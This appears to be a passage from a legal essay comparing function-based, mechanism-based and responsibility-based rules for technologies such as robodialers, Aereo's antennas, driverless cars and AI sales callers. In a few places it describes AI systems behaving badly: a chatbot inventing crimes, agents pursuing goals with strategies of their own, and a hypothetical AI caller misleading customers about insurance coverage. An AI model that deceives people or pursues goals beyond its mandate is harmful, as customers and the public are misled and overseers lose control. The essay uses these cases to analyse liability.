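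Duguid also warned of a "torrent of robocalls" and called number generators a "senescent technology". The Court answered that only Congress could update the definition. Most modern equipment now falls outside the rule because it works from stored lists, such as a company's existing customers, as JD Supra explains. The Court suggested in a footnote that a dialler might still count if it used a generator to set the calling order for a ready-made list. On that view, if two machines called the same 5,000 people, only calls from the one that shuffled the list would need consent. The Ninth Circuit rejected this view in 2022 and held that the generator must produce the phone numbers themselves.

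Another footnote contrasts the dialler rule with the TCPA's ban on artificial and prerecorded voices, which the Court said applies "irrespective of the type of technology used". The justices were not interpreting the word "artificial", but the remark makes it harder for Larkfield to argue that newer speech technology falls outside the ban. The voice rule still defines the technology by how it works, but in much more general terms than the dialler rule.

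### Aereo's tiny antennas

Aereo charged a monthly fee to let people watch broadcast television over the internet. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned that person an antenna, saved a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it a few seconds behind the live signal. Two subscribers watching the same programme used two antennas and two copies.

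This was a strange way to do what one good antenna could do, and Judge Denny Chin, dissenting in the Second Circuit, called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance". But it had a legal purpose. Copyright owners control performances of their work "to the public". Aereo made a mere-tool claim, arguing that it only supplied equipment that worked like a home antenna and video recorder, so its subscribers did the performing. It also argued that each transmission went to a single person and so was not public.

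In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Aereo. Justice Breyer conceded that the Copyright Act does not clearly separate a company that performs from one that only supplies equipment, so he relied on the Act's history. In 1968 and 1974, the Court had held that early cable systems, which put antennas on hills and ran cables to people's homes, did not perform the programmes they carried. Congress rewrote the law in 1976, largely to reverse those decisions. Breyer found that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to those cable companies and that the technical differences did not matter to viewers or broadcasters.

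Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that whoever chooses the content performs it, and that Aereo's subscribers made every choice. He compared the company to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card". He also objected that the majority had not said how closely a service must resemble cable television. If the test was whether it offered live television, Aereo could escape the law by making subscribers wait until a programme had ended. Scalia agreed that the law ought not to allow Aereo's service, and thought the networks' other copyright claims might stop it, but he considered it Congress's job to close loopholes.

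Scalia's objection is a good one for later companies, which cannot tell from the ruling how similar a service must be to be covered. But Breyer had better grounds for his comparison than most functional equivalence claims offer, because Congress had already legislated about the thing he compared Aereo to. The Copyright Act also covers transmission "by means of any device or process", whereas the TCPA names a particular kind of generator. Four justices, including Breyer and Sotomayor, were in the majority in both cases.

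### Aereo's request to be a cable company

A compulsory licence lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for fees set by law, without negotiating with each copyright owner. After its defeat, Aereo applied for that licence, arguing that the Court had just likened it to a cable company. King & Wood Mallesons describes this as an about-turn. The Copyright Office replied in July 2014 that the licence does not cover retransmission over the internet, though Next TV's *Judge Denies Aereo Request for Emergency Action* reports that the Office put the request on hold and did not finally refuse it.

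Judge Alison Nathan rejected the same argument in October, saying that Aereo was "[d]oing its best to turn lemons into lemonade", according to Next TV. In the passage Techdirt reproduces, she held that a service can perform in much the same way as a cable system without being one for every other purpose of the Copyright Act. Her order, which SCOTUSblog's *Aereo blocked from real-time TV rebroadcasts* describes as nationwide, barred Aereo from retransmitting programmes as they aired. Aereo filed for bankruptcy the following month.

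The result seems harsh, since Aereo got a cable company's burden without the benefit of its licence. But it follows, because the Court made the comparison to interpret one word, "perform", and the licence had its own definition of a cable system. A company that persuaded a court that its AI voice was equivalent to a live agent under the TCPA would have the same difficulty if it then sought another advantage that the law gives human callers.

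### A car with no human driver

Google planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and in November 2015 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, how those standards would apply. The standards define a driver as the occupant who sits directly behind the steering controls, and nobody in Google's car would fit that description.

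In a letter from its chief counsel, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat Google's self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that because no one in the car could drive, the driver had to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Google had asked NHTSA to treat the software as the driver for some standards and the passenger in the front left seat as the driver for others, depending on which reading would let the car comply. NHTSA refused to treat the passenger as the driver because that passenger could not steer.

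Treating the software as the driver solved fewer problems than Google had hoped. The standards raised three kinds of difficulty:

- *Wording that software could satisfy.* One standard limits reflections from a brake light that might be visible to the driver. NHTSA thought Google might be able to certify that its car kept glare out of the software's "eyes".
- *Wording that NHTSA could not test.* Drivers must have a certain view behind the car. NHTSA agreed that sensors could supply the information, but it had no procedure for checking whether they informed the system as well as mirrors inform a person.
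- *Wording that software could not satisfy.* The brake standard requires a "foot control". The software had no feet and the car had no pedal, and NHTSA said it could not overcome such plain language by interpretation, even if the car stopped safely.

For the last two kinds, NHTSA told Google that the agency would have to write new rules, and that in the meantime the company could apply for exemptions by showing that its car was equally safe.

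NHTSA's position is not entirely consistent. It read the foot-control requirement literally but not the definition of a driver, which is also plain. Software neither occupies a car nor sits behind a steering wheel. One defence is that a literal reading would have left every provision about drivers with no one to apply to, whereas the foot-control requirement had an obvious meaning that Google's car failed to meet. The letter also shows that an agency can accept a claim of functional equivalence and still be unable to act on it, because someone must first design a test of whether the machine does the job as well as a person.

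The interpretation took NHTSA twelve weeks, but the new rules have taken over ten years and are still unfinished. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier rule on protecting occupants added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". In March 2026, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* proposed that cars without such controls need not display which gear they are in. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reports that a June proposal would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive. NHTSA would keep the limits on stopping distance. These proposals remove requirements for parts that only a human needs, and they don't depend on calling the software a driver.

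In *Structuring Techlaw*, a general framework for legal problems that new technologies cause, Crootof and Ard (2021) distinguish between extending existing law, creating new law and reassessing a whole legal regime. Breyer extended existing law to Aereo, while Sotomayor left any new law to Congress. NHTSA extended the word "driver" but needed new law for the brake pedal.

### The case for regulating what a technology does

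Lawmakers often call function-based rules "technology-neutral", but the term is vague. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, separates its possible meanings, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, asks whether neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". A rule may be neutral because it names no technology, or because it burdens no technology more than another. A law that forbids anyone to treat patients without a personal licence is neutral only in the first sense, because it names no technology but excludes software, which cannot get a licence.

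One argument for function-based rules is that they are harder to evade. Aereo designed its system around the details of copyright law, and a rule based on the number of antennas would have let that design succeed. But a company can also change what its product does just enough to fall outside a functional rule, as in Scalia's example of the one-hour delay. That kind of evasion usually costs more, though. Many subscribers who want to watch a football match live would not pay to see it after it has finished, but they would never notice which antenna received it.

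Function-based rules may also last longer. Congress wrote "any device or process" in 1976, and the phrase still applied to internet streaming in 2014, while the 1991 dialler definition missed most of the equipment in use thirty years later. But broad words can come to cover far more than anyone intended. A law against unsolicited calls from any equipment that stores and dials numbers might have seemed reasonable in 1991, but by 2021 it would have applied to practically everyone with a phone.

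Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenges the Copyright Act's policy of treating old and new technologies alike. A response, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but blames some of the errors on courts that did not apply neutrality faithfully. The remedy in its title would have suited Aereo. If the cable licence had been available regardless of how a service delivered its programmes, Aereo could have paid the fees and stayed in business, and the networks would have received some money. UNCITRAL avoided some of the uncertainty in its rules on electronic signatures by listing in advance the functions that count.

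The third argument is equal treatment. Its most ambitious defender is Ryan Abbott, who represented Stephen Thaler in the DABUS patent cases and set out his principle of AI legal neutrality in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). One of his examples is tax. Suppose a company can pay an employee $50,000 or buy software that does the same work for $52,000. In the United States, the employer also pays 7.65% in payroll tax, which raises the cost of the employee to $53,825. The company therefore buys the software, even though the employee would be cheaper without the tax.

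Abbott applies the same idea to accidents. If an automated car replaces a human driver and hits someone, he would ask whether it drove as carefully as a reasonable person, instead of applying the stricter liability that manufacturers can face for defective products. Stricter rules for machines could discourage people from buying cars that drive more safely than they do. Once machines are clearly safer, he would raise the standard for human drivers to match.

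Neutrality works best when a machine replaces a person one for one. Kaminski writes in *The Developing Law of AI* that early discussion of AI law concentrated on this "substitution effect", with questions such as what happens to liability when an automated car replaces a driver. But Larkfield would replace forty callers with software that can call 20,000 people a day, and households would notice the difference even if the law treated each call alike. Abbott would let safety or accountability override his default, and call volume could perhaps be another reason to override it. But then neutrality does little to resolve the disputes over telemarketing, law and medicine, because regulators in all three defend stricter treatment on such grounds.

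### The case for regulating how a technology works

The best argument for mechanism-based rules is that they give companies fair notice. Maxwell (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, points out that a company can easily understand a standard that requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will achieve a required result. Small companies find this hardest. A carmaker knows whether its car has a brake pedal without testing anything, but needs a track, instruments and an agreed road surface to know whether the car stops within a certain distance. Fair notice matters more when penalties are severe, as they are under the TCPA.

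Regulators can reduce this problem by combining the approaches. Maxwell notes that some neutral regulations give examples of technologies that will satisfy them while leaving companies free to use others. This helps companies whose products match an example, but a company with a new design still has to guess whether it complies.

Courts can also apply mechanism-based rules more predictably. Whether a machine generates numbers is a factual question that two judges will probably answer the same way, while they may well disagree about whether an AI caller gives people the "equivalent" of a conversation with a human. A counterargument is that this predictability has limited value if courts are deciding the wrong question. After *Duguid*, companies know fairly precisely which diallers need consent, but the rule no longer has much to do with whether people receive unwanted calls.

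The remaining argument is that people and machines differ even when they do the same job. Besides handling different volumes, they make mistakes in different patterns. If one of Larkfield's forty human agents misreads an exclusion in the policy, about 500 of its 20,000 customers hear the wrong answer. If the AI system misreads it, all 20,000 may hear it. But Larkfield can correct the software once, whereas forty people need training, so the difference does not always favour the human agents. Accountability differs too. A human agent can lose a job or a licence and can testify about what they meant, though a recording of the AI's calls may be better evidence than anyone's memory.

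A supporter of function-based rules can accept all of this and still object that a rule could limit volume or require testing for repeated errors directly. But regulators can often measure such effects only after people have suffered them, or at great expense, so they use the mechanism as a less expensive substitute. How well this works depends on how closely the mechanism tracks the harm. The 1991 dialler definition suited the problem of blocked emergency lines, because random dialling itself blocked them, but it was a poor fit for the broader problem of unwanted marketing. The CFPB's distinction between scoring systems and judgmental systems fits its purpose better, because statistical validation bears directly on whether to trust a lender's use of an applicant's age.

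### Making the responsible company answer

A third kind of rule places the duty on whoever makes or uses the software, without classifying it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the best-known argument for this approach. Many areas of law, including copyright, free speech and criminal law, make liability depend on intent. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so these rules might shield companies that use AI from liability. OpenAI's defence in the Nippon case relies partly on this gap.

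Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in interest. They would judge those people by objective standards, based on what someone did and the risk it created, regardless of anyone's intentions. The law already uses such standards, for example to decide whether a driver was careless. Companies' duties would cover how they design and train AI, and their decision to use it at all.

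A chatbot might falsely tell users that a well-known politician was convicted of theft. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The chatbot arguably knows nothing, and nobody at the company saw the reply. Under an objective standard, the politician would not have to prove that the chatbot knew its claim was false. A court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps, such as testing how often its chatbot invents crimes and blocking such claims when it has no source.

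This approach weakens both of Larkfield's arguments. Larkfield is a corporation whether or not its software resembles a live agent, so a duty placed on Larkfield applies either way. New York's bill on chatbots that act as professionals and California's Assembly Bill 316 both put the burden on companies.

Some writers think the law should still consider intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional under a particular legal rule. As Jones Walker explains, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns its conduct to somebody. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and hold a developer, a user or another company responsible, without treating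 the software as a legal person.

A legislature writing a new statute can leave out the intent requirement, as Ayres and Balkin recommend. A judge applying an old statute that requires intent usually cannot, so the attribution approach may be the only way to hold the company liable. Its weakness is that a company would not know in advance whether a court would find that its software had acted intentionally.

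*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, because they might otherwise do things that would be illegal if a person did them. This treats AI like a human in order to restrict it instead of exempting it, and it could prevent harm that a lawsuit would only compensate. But the proposal is incomplete where the law deliberately treats people and machines differently. For example, an AI caller that followed every rule for live agents would phone people without the consent that the TCPA requires for artificial voices.

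Duties on companies also have gaps. A developer can argue that a harm was unforeseeable because its system caused it in a new or obscure way, and Assembly Bill 316 leaves this defence open. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that accepting this reasoning would assign responsibility wrongly. That seems right in many cases. Larkfield may not be able to predict which false discount its AI system will invent, but it can easily foresee that the system will sometimes invent one. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies share the work, for instance if one trained the model, another built the calling service and a third wrote the sales pitch instructions. The company that a customer can identify may also have no money to pay compensation.

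### One sales product under three rules

Suppose a state wants to protect people from bad sales calls and considers three simplified rules. A mechanism-based rule would require consent before anyone makes a sales call in a synthetic voice. A function-based rule would require consent before a company contacts more than 1,000 people a day by phone or text to sell something. A responsibility rule would make a company pay for losses caused by false statements made on its behalf, if reasonable care would have prevented them.

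Larkfield could sell its life insurance in four ways, without consent in any of them:

| Larkfield's method | Voice rule | Volume rule | Responsibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI voice calls 20,000 people a day and tells the truth | Breaks it | Breaks it | No liability |
| The same AI holds the same conversations by text | Complies | Breaks it | No liability |
| Forty employees each call 30 people a day and tell the truth | Complies | Breaks it | No liability |
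| An AI voice calls 900 people a day and says the policy covers existing illnesses, which it does not | Breaks it | Complies | Liable for losses |

The voice rule would no longer apply if Larkfield switched to text, even though its customers would receive just as many messages from the same software. The state could extend the rule to AI-written texts, but it would then have to decide how much of a message the AI must write for the rule to apply. The definition of AI calls that the FCC proposed in 2024 has the same problem. The voice rule also doesn't prohibit deception, so if the 900 people in the last row had agreed to receive AI calls, Larkfield could mislead them without breaking it.

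The volume rule still applies after the switch to text, but it also applies to the forty employees, whose calls may be no worse than those of any other small sales team. A higher limit would exempt them but also allow more automated calls. And Larkfield could set up twenty companies that each contact 1,000 people a day, unless the state counted them together. Deciding when to count companies together would bring back some of the uncertainty that a simple number was supposed to avoid.

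Under the responsibility rule, Larkfield pays when its AI system misleads someone, just as it would if a human caller had. But the customer may discover the false statement only when an insurer refuses a claim years later, and must then prove what the voice said. The rule also does nothing about 20,000 truthful calls, because each one irritates the recipient for a minute but causes no financial loss. The state could set a fixed payment for every unwanted call, as the TCPA does, but it would then need to define an unwanted call, perhaps by the voice or the number of calls.

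A state could also adopt all three rules, and each of the four methods would then break at least one. Larkfield could still have its AI system text 900 recently widowed people a day with truthful messages, each carefully worded to frighten them into buying.
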